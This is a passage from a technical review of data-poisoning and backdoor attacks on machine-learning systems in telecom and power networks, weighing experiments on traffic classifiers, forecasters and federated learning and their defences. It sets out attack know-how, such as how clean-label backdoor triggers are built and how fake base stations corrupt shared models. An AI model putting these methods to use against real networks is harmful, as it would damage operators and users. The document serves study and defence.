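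Suppose a controller admits traffic until the predicted load reaches 900 packets a second. If the prediction is 50 packets too low, the real load is 950 and the delay doubles. If it is 100 too low, the link is full and the queue grows without limit. With a target of 500 packets a second, the same two errors raise the delay from 2.0 milliseconds to only 2.2 and 2.5 milliseconds. So a forecast good enough to let an operator run its links at 90% of capacity instead of 50% also makes the network more sensitive to poisoning.

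### Choosing between two cells

Suppose a controller connects each phone to whichever of two cells has the higher predicted throughput. Cell A's true throughput is 20.0 Mbit/s and cell B's is 19.9. If the model overestimates B by 1%, it predicts 20.1 for B, and the controller connects every phone to B. Each phone loses 0.1 Mbit/s, which is half the prediction error.

If B really offers 10 Mbit/s, the same 1% bias gives a prediction of 10.1 Mbit/s and nobody moves. The model would have to predict more than twice B's real throughput before users moved, but each user who moved would then lose 10 Mbit/s. With a wider gap between the options, it takes a larger error to change the decision, but each user loses more when it changes.

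In a choice like this, the loss per user cannot exceed the error in the predicted difference between the cells. Losses can be larger when users slow each other down. Suppose each cell can send 1,000 packets a second and already carries 400, and 50 users in the overlap between the cells each send 10 more. If the predictions for the two cells are about equal, small random errors will split the users roughly evenly. Each cell then carries 650 packets a second, with a mean delay of 2.9 milliseconds. A consistent bias large enough to outweigh those random errors sends all 50 users to B. B then carries 900 packets a second, and the mean delay there is 10 milliseconds. A controller that updates its predictions as B fills up would correct some of this, provided the reports of B's load are true. Habler and colleagues list a model that assigns all users to one cell as a way to deny service.

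The experimental evidence that steering decisions are this sensitive comes from manipulating data at run time, not during training. In *Rogue Cell*, Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 moving users and six cells run by different operators. In the attack, which they call APATE, one cell falsified its own KPIs so that the traffic-steering model would predict better service there. The motive is money, since an operator may earn more by serving more users.

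The dishonest cell served 10.61 users on average, up from 4.27 in a matching run without the attack, which is about 2.5 times as many, or 148.5% more. The paper reports the increase as 248.5%, but that is the ratio. Nearly all the extra users came from a single neighbour, whose average fell from 14.34 to 8.21, while none of the other four cells changed by as much as one user. One would expect this if only users with a close second choice moved. The results count users but don't measure how much their service suffered, so they show a large change in decisions but not the decision loss. They also don't show how much false training data would have the same effect, because the model itself was sound.

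A single false forecast can also change some decisions and leave others alone, so checking only some of them can miss the harm. *Mind the Intention* (2026) planted a backdoor in a model that forecasts solar power for a small simulated electricity network, then triggered it to make the forecast too high. The two voltage controls it examined did not change. But the batteries did not charge enough in advance, the network had to buy power at peak prices, and evening charging of electric cars was cut or interrupted.

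### Why bias does more harm than random error

Random errors do less harm than a constant bias of the same size because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In the queueing example, a prediction that is always 50 packets too low gives a delay of 20 milliseconds. If it is 50 too low half the time and 50 too high the other half, the delays are 20 and 6.7 milliseconds, which average 13.3. In the capacity example, a forecast that is always 5 units too low gives a 22% chance of overload, while one that is randomly 5 too low or 5 too high gives about 13%.

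The harm from bias also depends on its direction. With the prices in the table, a forecast that is always 5 too high has a decision loss of 1.8, less than the 2.2 from random errors of the same size. Bias is worse when it makes the more expensive mistake more likely, and an attacker can choose the direction.

The difference between biased and random errors is larger when a decision depends on a total. Suppose 100 cells share one link to the rest of the network, and the forecast for each is off by 5 units. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the total is about 50 units. If all 100 forecasts are 5 units too low, the total is 500 units too low.

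The effects of bias can also accumulate over time. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) studied this in Brazil's electricity system, which relies on hydropower. If planners overestimate how much water will flow into the reservoirs, they use too much of what is stored. Later they have to run expensive thermal power stations, and cut customers off when those reach their limit. Over 2,000 simulations of five years each, the average cost of thermal generation and power cuts was about seven times as high under the optimistic policy as under the alternative. Nobody had poisoned those forecasts, and most network decisions have no equivalent of a reservoir, so the result is best read as an extreme case of what a lasting bias can do.

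Random corruption of training data did much less harm in experiments by Zhang, Amin and Perakis, though on different problems. They added random noise to the labels of 20% or 30% of the training records and measured decision loss on clean test cases. Compared with training on clean labels, the loss rose by 28% on randomly generated problems and 18% on a route-finding task. With a small neural network as the predictor, it rose by only 6% on a similar task. The harm was modest for such large fractions of corrupted labels, probably because noise without a preferred direction partly averages out during training.

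An attacker can be more effective by choosing records according to their effect on decisions. For defence, the same paper extends the influence function to estimate how far each training record moves a prediction towards or away from the nearest boundary between actions. A record with little effect on average error can have a large effect on decisions if it affects predictions already close to a boundary.

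(Some models train on decision loss directly, instead of on prediction error. That doesn't make them immune. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, cites earlier work in which poisoning attacks on such models were effective, though Farhat's own experiments used run-time manipulation.)

### How average accuracy hides the problem

In the capacity example, even a perfect forecast of the mean has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 units, because demand varies that much. A constant bias of 5 units raises the error to 11.2. This 12% increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary drift, but the same bias more than doubles the overloads.

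If an attacker biases only one busy hour a day, the error over all hours rises much less, from 10 to 10.05 (0.5%), but the chance of overload in that hour still rises from 10% to 22%. If the model learns each hour's demand from past values for the same hour, the attacker can create this bias by lowering every record for the busy hour by 5 units. These records make up about 4% of the total, and none of them looks unusual.

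Even without an attack, a model with a good accuracy score can lead to bad network decisions. Standard error measures treat a forecast that is too low the same as one that is too high, so a model trained on them predicts near the middle of the distribution. *Multivariate and Multi-step Traffic Prediction for NextG Networks with SLA Violation Constraints* (2023) notes that an operator who allocates exactly what such a model predicts will break its service agreements nearly 50% of the time. Recording overloads and spare capacity separately for each cell and hour, as well as the average error, would therefore help an operator notice a harmful bias.

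### Feedback through retraining

The calculations so far assume a fixed bias, but a poisoned model can help to produce its own next training set. Habler and colleagues describe how this could happen in traffic steering, where the operator keeps retraining the models on measurements from phones and cells that nobody checks for this kind of manipulation. Compromised phones could send manipulated signals that cause the models to misjudge which users have a problem and how good their service is. The network stores these signals with the wrong classifications and later trains on both, so the new model makes mistakes about honest users too.

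This is a threat analysis. The passage is headed "Poisoning Attack Implementation", but it reports no poisoning experiment. The team instead tested a run-time attack on a model that sorts signals into four classes, from poor to excellent. They found inputs that the model classified as poor but that were excellent by the experts' thresholds. Their software used a fixed dataset from a simulator rather than live data, so it could not have shown whether errors build up over successive rounds of training.

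Whether they do depends largely on where the labels come from. In that dataset, the labels came from fixed thresholds set by experts, so a model's wrong answers would not become labels, although false signal readings could still get into the training data. The loop that Habler and colleagues describe can occur only if a system treats its own past classifications as correct.

In a simple model, false reports push a forecast down by 1 unit at every retraining, and a share *r* of the previous model's bias carries over because part of the training data comes from that model's output. The bias then settles at 1/(1 − *r*) units. With no carry-over, it stays at 1. With *r* = 0.8, it grows to 1.8 after the second round, 2.4 after the third, and eventually 5. In the capacity example, this growth from 1 to 5 units raises the decision loss from 0.09 to 2.7 with no increase in the amount of poison. If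 the attacker then stops, the bias takes eight more rounds of retraining to fall below 1 unit. The value 0.8 is only an illustration, and *r* in a real system could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Forecasting models can have a milder form of the same problem even when no model labels their training data. A cell with a capacity of 107.8 cannot record more traffic than that. If the demand it turns away disappears, the recorded mean is 98.8 when the true mean is 100. The next forecast then starts 1.2 units too low, even if the attacker has gone. At the correct capacity of 112.8, the recorded mean would be 99.5, so the network had a slight bias of the same kind before anyone attacked it.

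### Measured harm to decisions

A few experiments have poisoned training data and then measured the resulting decisions. One of them, on an emulated mobile network, recorded a loss of throughput. *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind in a simulation of cell sleep control. One large base station stays on, while 20 small ones each use a reinforcement-learning controller to choose between active mode, sleep (50% of full power) and deep sleep (15%). The controllers train a shared model by federated learning.

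With three of the 20 participants compromised and about 5% of the training data altered, throughput fell by 10.2% and energy efficiency by 3.9%. The 5% seems to refer to the attackers' own data, which would make it about 0.75% of all records if every participant holds the same amount. Energy efficiency here means throughput divided by energy used, so the two figures imply that energy use fell by 6% to 7%, and an operator who judged the controller by its electricity bill alone would have seen an improvement. The drop in both throughput and energy use fits a controller that puts cells to sleep when users need them.

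Tampering directly with the model updates did far more damage in the same simulation, cutting throughput by as much as 69.3%. According to the researchers, poisoned data is weaker because it has an effect only when a training step uses it, and because the clean data counteracts it.

The most direct measurement of the consequences of bad decisions comes from a study of electricity grids, which are another kind of network. Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow, finding the cheapest combination of generator outputs that meets demand without overloading any line. Conventional solvers are reliable but slow, so researchers train neural networks on solved examples to give an answer almost immediately. In *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025) poisoned the training data of three such models. They used a simplified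 version of the problem, with 200 examples from a test grid with 200 connection points. The attacker altered each demand figure by up to 75% to make the models set generation higher than necessary.

The models differ in how they handle the physical limits of the grid. During training, the penalty method penalises plans that break the limits. DC3 adjusts each plan after producing it, in a fixed number of steps. LOOP-LC converts every output into a plan that satisfies the limits. In the table, the cost gap is how far a plan's cost is from the cheapest valid plan's cost, as a share of the cheapest valid plan's cost. The violation is the average distance between a model's plan and the nearest plan that the grid could carry out.

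| Method | Cost gap, clean | Cost gap, poisoned | Violation, clean | Violation, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 11% | 220% | 0.06 | 30.0 |
| DC3 | 1.7% | 277% | 0.10 | 33.3 |
| LOOP-LC | 3.8% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

DC3 had the smallest cost gap on clean data and the largest after poisoning. The two largest cost gaps are hard to interpret because no grid could carry out those plans and incur their costs. LOOP-LC gives the clearest measure of decision loss because its plans still worked after poisoning. Their cost gap nearly tripled. A final step that forces every action to respect the limits kept the plans workable but didn't prevent the extra cost.

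We can learn little from the experiment about small poisoned fractions, since the attack appears to have altered all 200 examples. Agah and colleagues chose the 75% limit because they thought operators would notice values that doubled or dropped to zero. They considered smaller changes hard to spot because most input values were tiny, but they did not test this with a detector or with real operators. The models output the decision directly, with no separate forecast, so the experiment cannot be used to measure how much harm a given forecast error does.

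## Experiments on traffic classifiers

A traffic classifier reads a summary of some network connections and decides, for example, whether an infected computer made them. The main reference for experiments on poisoning these models is *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, by a team at Northeastern University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The earlier attacks it cites poisoned 2% to 20% of the training data, while its own attack worked with 0.1%.

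### An attacker who can only add traffic

The attacker in the experiments controls one or a few computers on the victim's network. These computers can make extra connections, but the attacker cannot change or remove other traffic, choose the labels or interfere with training. The attacker aims to plant a clean-label backdoor. While the operator collects training data, the attacker's computers add a trigger, which is a pattern of extra connections, to some benign traffic. Malware later makes the same connections alongside its usual ones so that the classifier labels it benign. The attacker designs the trigger using a small labelled dataset similar to the victim's.

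The data come from Zeek, a monitoring program that logs each connection. The researchers grouped connections by 30-second window, internal address and destination port, and summarized each group as one record with statistics such as the number of connections using each protocol and the largest number of bytes sent. The poisoned fraction is a share of these records. One computer can produce a record every 30 seconds on a single port, so it could poison 0.1% of a million records in a little over eight hours.

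Most of the tests used CTU-13, a recording of a university network that includes a botnet called Neris (a botnet is a group of infected computers under one attacker's control). Very few of the recording's about 9 million connections are malicious. Other tests used a botnet dataset from 2018 and a traffic dataset from 2016, in which the classifier has to tell video from file transfers or chat. A company might use such a classifier to enforce a ban on video.

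The experiments tested attacks on two types of model, gradient boosting and an ordinary feed-forward neural network. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

### How well the backdoor worked

On CTU-13, both clean models have an accuracy of 99.9%. That says little, because botnet traffic is so rare that a model could score well by calling everything benign. The researchers therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of botnet records that the model catches):

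F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gradient-boosting model had a precision of 0.996, a recall of 0.925 and an F1 of 0.959. The neural network had the same accuracy, but its F1 was 0.927 and it missed 11% of botnet records.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training records gave the attack a success rate of up to 0.7 against gradient boosting, and poisoning 1% raised it to 0.95. F1 on clean data fell by less than 0.037 on average. A drop of 0.037 would still matter, because if gradient boosting's F1 fell by that much and its precision stayed the same, it would miss about 14% of botnet records instead of 7.5%.

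Those success rates are averages of five runs, and the results varied widely between runs, partly because the triggers differed in size. The neural network was harder to attack. The original trigger had a success rate of about 0.7 against it, and a shortened version about 0.4.

The team also tried a generated trigger, in which a statistical model filled in the less important details to resemble normal traffic. Its success rate against the neural network was above 0.7, but poisoning may account for little of this. In a follow-up paper, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) warn that this trigger often fools the neural network even when nobody has poisoned it, which is run-time manipulation rather than poisoning. The attack success rate can't separate the two effects, since it counts every record that a clean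 model gets right without the trigger and the poisoned model gets wrong with it. A fairer test would also run the clean model on the triggered records and subtract its errors.

The follow-up repeated the original attack on gradient boosting and got similar results, but it came from much the same group and used the same dataset. The attack succeeded 51% of the time with 0.1% of the records poisoned and 86% of the time with 0.5%. Poisoning more than 0.5% made little further difference.

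### Why a few records are enough

A poisoned record with a correct label would normally change a model very little. If a benign record has an unusual value in a feature that the model barely uses, the model still classifies the record correctly from its other features, so learning the unusual value would hardly reduce the training loss.

The attack instead changes, in benign records, the features that the model uses to recognise the botnet. These records then look malicious, and the model misclassifies them at first. As the influence formula showed, records that a model predicts badly have the most influence on its parameters. During training, the model can correct these errors by learning that one combination of values means "benign". Few clean records contradict that rule because the combination is rare.

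This account is partly an interpretation, but the results fit it. Triggers built from eight randomly chosen features worked only occasionally, while those built from the eight most important features worked better on average. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's model to find the important features, because a simple decision tree trained on the attacker's own data ranked features at least as usefully as repeated queries to the victim's classifier did.

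### The same attack on learned features

The attack was much less effective when the classifier used features from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the input from them. The team trained an autoencoder on blocks of 100 connections and gave the compressed numbers to a neural-network classifier. The table compares the results with those of the 2024 follow-up.

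| Share of records poisoned | Success: gradient boosting, traffic statistics | Success: neural network, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | not tested |
| 0.5% | 86% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 88% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 86% | 17% |
| 5% | 80% | 41% |
| 10% | not tested | 63% |

The trigger in the right-hand column was also large, at 50 of the 100 connections in a block.

An attacker directly controls many traffic statistics. For example, a single large connection can set the maximum number of bytes, and that value goes straight to the classifier. An autoencoder, by contrast, mixes all its inputs and learns to keep whatever helps it reconstruct the training data. A pattern in 0.5% of the blocks contributes little to the total reconstruction error, so the compressed features may lose most of it.

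The two columns differ in model and in how connections were grouped, as well as in features. But the neural network with ordinary statistics reached about 70%, so the type of model can't explain most of the gap. The autoencoder also offers little defence against an attacker who poisons more of the data. At 10% poisoning, the backdoor worked more than half the time, and F1 on clean data fell by only 0.007.

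Other attacks on learned features have also needed more poisoned data. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The attack reached a success rate of about 95% by poisoning 5% of the training signals, while two earlier attacks needed 12% and 15% to match it.

### Would an operator notice?

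*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* includes two tests of how well the poisoned data is hidden. One used an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that splits the data at random until each record is on its own, which takes fewer splits for unusual records. The researchers poisoned 1% of the data, trained the detector on clean records, and measured how well it ranked the poisoned ones.

They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the detector's average precision as it goes down its ranked list of suspect records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the same as the share of poisoned records, here 0.01. The detector scored between 0.045 and 0.099, about 5 to 10 times better than chance, but on average at least nine in ten of its suspect records were not poisoned.

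Its F1 scores were worse, at 0.012 to 0.019. Flagging every record would have given a precision of 0.01, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.02. So the ranking contained some information, but this was lost when the cut-off was applied to produce alarms. The generated trigger was meant to blend in, but it was not reliably harder to detect than the original. With one method of choosing features it was easier to detect, scoring 0.078 against 0.056 for the original.

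In the other test, the team measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the clean and poisoned training data, averaged over the fields in the connection log. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and, in its usual form, 1 for distributions with no values in common. All three triggers produced distances below 0.24, the distance between the benign traffic in the ordinary training and test data. Those two sets came from different recording periods.

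Drift of this size can hide poisoning. An operator who compares each new batch of training data with the last must tolerate a distance of about 0.24, or ordinary changes in traffic will keep causing false alarms. A poisoned batch with a smaller distance would pass this check.

The test is very easy to pass. Even if 1% of the data consisted of values that never occur in clean traffic, the most conspicuous kind of poison, the distance between the whole datasets would be only about 0.07. These values would have to make up at least 11% of the data for the distance to reach 0.24. However, the test counts connections, and 1% of the records could hold more than 1% of the connections. A small distance therefore mostly reflects the small size of the attack and is weak evidence of how well the poison imitates normal traffic. Severi and colleagues later isolated most of the records with the original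 trigger by comparing only the four most important features.

### Even smaller fractions

Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report backdoors that work with a far smaller fraction of poisoned data. They trained a neural network on a 2018 dataset with more than 80 features for each flow (the packets of one connection), and altered one or two features in some of the training flows. The backdoor's success rate for brute-force attacks, which try many passwords, was 0.28 with 0.001% of the training data poisoned, 0.79 with 0.002% and 1.00 with 0.005%. The paper presents 0.001% as enough for an effective backdoor, but 0.002% is a better estimate given these results.

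The attack needed the least poisoned data when it altered features based on timing, such as the total gap between packets. It needed more when it altered only one packet rate. When it altered two packet rates together, its average success rate rose quickly towards 1 even at the lowest fractions of poisoned data.

These percentages are small partly because the datasets are large. In a training set of 10 million flows, 0.005% is 500 flows. In the smaller chat-and-video test in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, 0.1% is a single record. If an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned records than on their share, as it often does for backdoors, the same attack will look more impressive in a larger dataset because those records make up a smaller percentage of it.

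Spelter and colleagues also edited the table of features directly, whereas a real attacker on a network could only send packets, from which the operator's software would calculate the features. Many features depend on each other; a flow's packet rate, for instance, is its number of packets divided by its duration. Changing the duration alone creates a row that no real traffic could have produced, and an operator could find it with a simple calculation.

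In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) instead inserted extra packets into recorded benign traffic, usually from one device, and used the normal software to calculate 115 statistics from the result. They trained neural networks on this data to recognise attacks on internet-connected devices and on an industrial pump system. When 2% of the training data came from the altered recording, the backdoor's success rate was between 0.39 and 0.98 across 12 tests. The lowest rate was for Mirai, a botnet for which the dataset was small.

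The attack still works when the attacker has to act through the packets, but it took hundreds of times more poisoned data than Spelter and colleagues needed. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the extra step, because the datasets and triggers also differed.

### Flipping labels takes more

Attackers who can change labels can use a simpler method, marking malicious training records as benign without adding a trigger. Chathoth and Lee compared this method with their backdoors. To make the classifier miss every attack of a given kind, they had to change between 15% and 80% of the labels. The comparison is a little unfair to label flipping, because none of their backdoors reached 100% success. But such a gap would be expected if a degradation attack has to outweigh the clean records.

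The damage may also appear suddenly as the share of flipped labels rises. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a test on a small classifier designed for a quantum computer. Flipping 5% or 10% of the attack labels had no measurable effect on attack detection. At 15%, the classifier missed 38.7% of attacks, a weakness that tests at the two lower fractions alone would not have revealed.

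The type of model also matters. Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, randomly flipped labels in data used to detect Android apps that steal information. The data describe the requests that apps make to the phone's operating system, not network traffic. At a nominal poisoned fraction of 25%, the accuracy of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, fell from 99.5% to 82.5%, while that of logistic regression fell from 97.4% to 93.0%. This is probably because decision trees can grow branches to fit individual wrong labels, whereas logistic regression fits one straight boundary to all the data, so random errors partly cancel out.

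However, their percentages are hard to interpret. At a nominal 100%, the models were still right 57% to 87% of the time. Models this accurate would have been wrong almost every time if the attack had reversed every label, so "100%" must mean something else.

In federated systems, bad labels at one participant may also harm the others. Demir, Jafari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security*, simulated 94 vehicles that each learn to recognise malicious safety messages without a central server. Each vehicle trains on its own data, then averages its model with those of the vehicles in radio range. Over repeated rounds, what each vehicle has learned spreads across the network.

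Without an attack, sharing raised the average accuracy from 68.1% to 80.0%. The researchers then flipped labels at the vehicles whose own models had been the most accurate. The table gives the average accuracy afterwards.

| Vehicles attacked | 25% of labels flipped | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 76.9% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 73.8% |
| 47 | 75.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| 70 | 75.4% | 71.7% | 62.3% | 53.1% |

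None of these attacks is small. If the vehicles hold equal amounts of data, the mildest attack flips about 7% of all labels and the most severe flips about 74%.

Demir and colleagues report that the errors spread over several hops, and their figures support this. With every label flipped at 25 vehicles, average accuracy across all 94 fell by 6.3 points. If only those 25 had become less accurate, their average would have fallen by 23.5 points. Even if that average had started at 86.4%, the best accuracy of any vehicle, it would have ended at about 63%. But the worst vehicle in the network still had 64.8%, so vehicles with clean data must have lost accuracy too.

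Sharing also dilutes the errors. With those 25 vehicles fully poisoned, the average was still higher than when every vehicle trained alone on clean data. The advantage disappeared only when the attacker reversed all the labels at half the vehicles, or at least three-quarters of the labels at 70 vehicles.

Federated experiments often assume attackers this powerful. In *BRFID* (2026), one dishonest participant out of three supplies 100 of the 300 decision trees in a shared intrusion detector.

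Some detectors store old examples and reuse them at each update so that they don't forget earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that a wrong label among these stored examples affects every later update.

An attacker who targets a rare class can make a model fail on it by flipping only a small share of all labels. The clearest example comes from outside networking. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a model that identifies vehicles by their sound, and about 3% of its training examples were trucks. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars changed only 0.5% of all labels but about one in six of the truck labels, and the model then mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars.

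Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Misclassifying every example of a class that makes up 3% of the data would lower accuracy by at most about 3 points, so an operator needs to track recall for each class separately.

### Recorded traffic and real networks

All the experiments on network traffic used recordings or simulations. The newest of the three datasets in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* is from 2018, and ordinary traffic changes quickly. Each botnet test covers only one or two malicious programs, and models trained on clean data detect them almost perfectly. In a busier network with many kinds of malware, more of the clean data might contradict the trigger, which would weaken the attack, but a less accurate classifier might be easier to mislead. The recordings are not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

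The attacker also had an unrealistic advantage in the CTU-13 tests. The researchers trained the classifier on traffic from two recording periods and tested it on a third, but they also took the attacker's dataset from the third period. A real attacker has to design the trigger before the operator trains the model, without a sample of the traffic the trigger will later be used on.

A bigger problem is that the original trigger consists of connections copied from real botnet traffic, and the attack works only if the operator labels them as benign. This could happen if the operator labels traffic by the computer it came from and thinks that computer is healthy. If the operator uses a security tool that examines the connections themselves, the tool might recognise the copied botnet traffic and label it as malicious. Training on the poisoned records would then lead the classifier to associate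 the trigger with malicious traffic, not with benign traffic as the attacker intended.

Network protocols also limit what an attacker can send. The researchers acknowledge that their generated triggers could include connections that TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, does not allow. TCP requires two computers to exchange certain messages in order, but the generator fills in log entries without checking that a valid exchange could produce them. Some Zeek log entries also depend on earlier connections, so if a trigger contains only one of two linked connections, the log may not match what the attacker planned.

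Chathoth and Lee found that badly made packets are easy to spot. When they copied existing packets into a recording, the analysis program Wireshark warned of reused port numbers and of replies to data that nobody had sent. They designed their own packets to avoid these warnings, and Wireshark gave none in the example they show. However, they tested the packets only in recordings. On a live network, other computers and firewalls would respond to the extra packets, and their responses would change the statistics that the attacker was trying to control.

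## Experiments on traffic forecasting

A traffic forecaster predicts how many calls, messages or megabytes a cell will carry over the next hour or so. Experiments show that an attacker can make these forecasts much less accurate. However, researchers have nearly always measured the forecast error, not the decisions that a network would base on the forecast. Several of the attacks tamper with model updates or with the inputs of a trained model rather than with the training data.

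### How forecasting differs from classification

The usual error measures don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low, even though this matters for decisions. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares.

Training examples for a forecaster also overlap in time. Suppose a model uses the last 24 hourly readings to predict the next one. Each training example covers 25 readings in a row, and the next example starts an hour later. One altered reading can appear in 25 examples, as an input in 24 of them and as the value to predict in one. Readings near the start or end of the data appear in fewer. Eight weeks of data from one cell contain 1,344 readings and make 1,320 examples, so altering a single reading can change 1.9% of the examples, though it is only 0.07% of the readings.

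In 24 of those 25 examples, an input is false but the answer is true, which mostly teaches the model to rely less on that input. Only one example has a false answer, so an attacker who wants forecasts to be consistently too low still has to alter many readings. The overlap also makes cleaning wasteful, because an operator who throws out every example containing a suspicious reading loses 25 examples for that one reading.

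Daily cycles in traffic can hide an altered reading. If a cell carries 5 GB an hour at night and 100 GB in the evening, a false reading of 40 GB at 4 a.m. is eight times the true value but passes any check on the overall range. Comparing it with the same hour on other days would expose it, but an extra 10 GB in the evening might pass even that test. Cycles can also reveal an attack. *Mind the Intention* notes that two existing attacks, when applied to electricity data, could produce readings of solar power at night.

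### False records from one base station in five

*Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) reports the most relevant experiment on false training data. Zheng and Li used records that Telecom Italia released for Milan and the province of Trentino, with separate figures for text messages, calls and internet use. They picked 100 cells at random in each area and treated each cell as one base station. A central server trained a neural network on all the cells' data except the last seven days, which served as clean test data.

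Twenty of the 100 base stations were malicious. Each had access only to its own traffic data and did not coordinate with the others. It could alter all of its training data, both the inputs and the target values, by up to 20% of the difference between its highest and lowest traffic. It chose the alterations by training stand-in models on its own data and searching for changes that raised their error. Random changes within the same limit did less damage.

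The table gives results for an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence step by step. The last column is for a filter described below.

| Data | MSE, clean | MSE, 20 of 100 base stations malicious | Increase | MSE with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, messages | 0.317 | 0.580 | 83% | 0.339 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 149% | 0.090 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 240% | 0.137 |
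| Trentino, messages | 2.01 | 3.60 | 79% | 2.43 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.67 | 1.14 | 70% | 1.54 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.85 | 6.40 | 66% | 3.11 |

With a second type of network, the increases ranged from 28% to 198%. On the Milan data, alterations designed for one type worked about as well against the other, so the attackers didn't need to know which one the server used. The increases are smaller in MAE, at 43% to 100% for the LSTM, because MAE doesn't square the errors and so gives less weight to large ones.

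If every cell supplies the same number of readings, the attackers control 20% of the records, so this is not a small attack. The algorithm also chooses alterations separately for each training example, so a reading that appears in several overlapping examples can have a different false value in each. A real base station couldn't do this if it reported a single series of readings that the server then cut into examples.

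Zheng and Li based the filter in the last column on the idea that real traffic rarely jumps from one reading to the next. It adds up the changes between neighbouring readings in each example and removes the 20% of examples with the largest totals. This lowered the error in five of the six cases. On the Trentino internet data, the error fell below the clean level, probably because the filter also removed genuine outliers. On the Trentino call data, the filter raised the error above the level caused by the attack alone.

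The test conditions favoured the filter. The filter removed the same share of the data as the attackers controlled, which an operator wouldn't know, and the attackers had not tried to evade it. Raising every reading in an example by the same amount would have left the changes between readings the same. Two better-known defences did worse. Removing the examples furthest from the average raised the error in five of the six cases, and adding random noise to the training data lowered it by at most 24%.

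### Dishonest updates and fake base stations

Zheng and Li also tested federated learning, again with 20 of 100 base stations malicious. The attackers changed their model updates but not their records, so this is model poisoning. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked ten base stations at random and averaged their updates. The attack raised the MSE from below 5 to above 35 million on every dataset.

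The same 20 base stations did far more damage this way because nothing limited the size of an update. If nine honest updates each raise a model parameter by 1 and one dishonest update lowers it by 1,000, the average update lowers it by 99.1. False records did less damage, as in the simulation of cell sleep control, partly because each record could differ from the truth by only a limited amount.

A 20% share of participants can't be compared directly with a 20% share of records, because a participant might hold many records, few or none, and may send an update that no set of records would produce. The malicious share of the participants chosen can also vary from round to round. If 20 of 100 base stations are malicious and ten are chosen at random each round, the chance that at least five of the ten are malicious is about 2.5% in any one round, but the chance of this happening at least once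 in 100 rounds is about 92%.

The usual protections failed because of these bad rounds. For example, a server can take the median of the updates instead of the mean, but that stops working once half the updates in a round are malicious. With the median, the MSE still ended between about 87,000 and 3.8 million.

A check on the size of the updates helped much more. The attackers had to shrink theirs to pass it. When the server also ignored the updates that differed most from the others, the final MSE was 5% to 91% higher than without an attack.

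*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* describes a later attack that connects fake base stations to the network, which it argues takes fewer resources than taking over real ones. Each fake base station sends updates that push the shared model towards a bad model chosen in advance, and it needs only the starting model and the current shared model to do this. The researchers call this "fake traffic injection", although the server receives false model updates, not false traffic records.

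They tested it on internet traffic from 100 cells in Milan. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) when the server used the median. The right-hand column is for Zheng and Li's federated attack, which they modified to use compromised base stations instead of fake ones.

| Share of malicious base stations | MAE, fake base stations | MAE, Zheng and Li's attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 0.211 |
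| 5% | 0.229 | 0.213 |
| 10% | 0.258 | 0.214 |
| 20% | 100 or more | 0.269 |
| 30% | 100 or more | 5.99 |
| 40% | 100 or more | 100 or more |

With 10% fake base stations the forecasts were 22% worse, and with 20% they were useless. The researchers capped the errors at 100, so the table can't show how far above that they rose. The results also vary between tests. For Zheng and Li's attack at 20% with the median, this table gives an MAE of 0.269, while another in the same paper gives 0.217.

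The paper also proposes a defence, global-local inconsistency detection (GLID). For each parameter of the model, the server compares the values from all the base stations and discards those more than a set distance from the mean, by default three standard deviations. It then averages the rest, giving more weight to values near the mean. When 20% of base stations were malicious, GLID kept the MAE at 0.211 or 0.212 against five other attacks. Against the fake base stations, the MAE was 72.4, more than 300 times the normal error. The paper presents this as a relative success because every other defence reached the cap of 100.

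The three-standard-deviation limit may be part of the problem. If 20% of base stations send the same extreme value, they pull the mean towards it and increase the standard deviation. The value is then at most two standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is, so the rule never discards it. The maximum is three standard deviations if 10% of base stations send the value, and about 4.4 if 5% do. This can't be the whole explanation, since GLID did stop other attacks by the same number of base stations.

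The exact size of the failure is also doubtful. The paper gives an MSE of 27.5 alongside the MAE of 72.4, but an MSE cannot be smaller than the square of the MAE, which here is about 5,240. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or they are on different scales.

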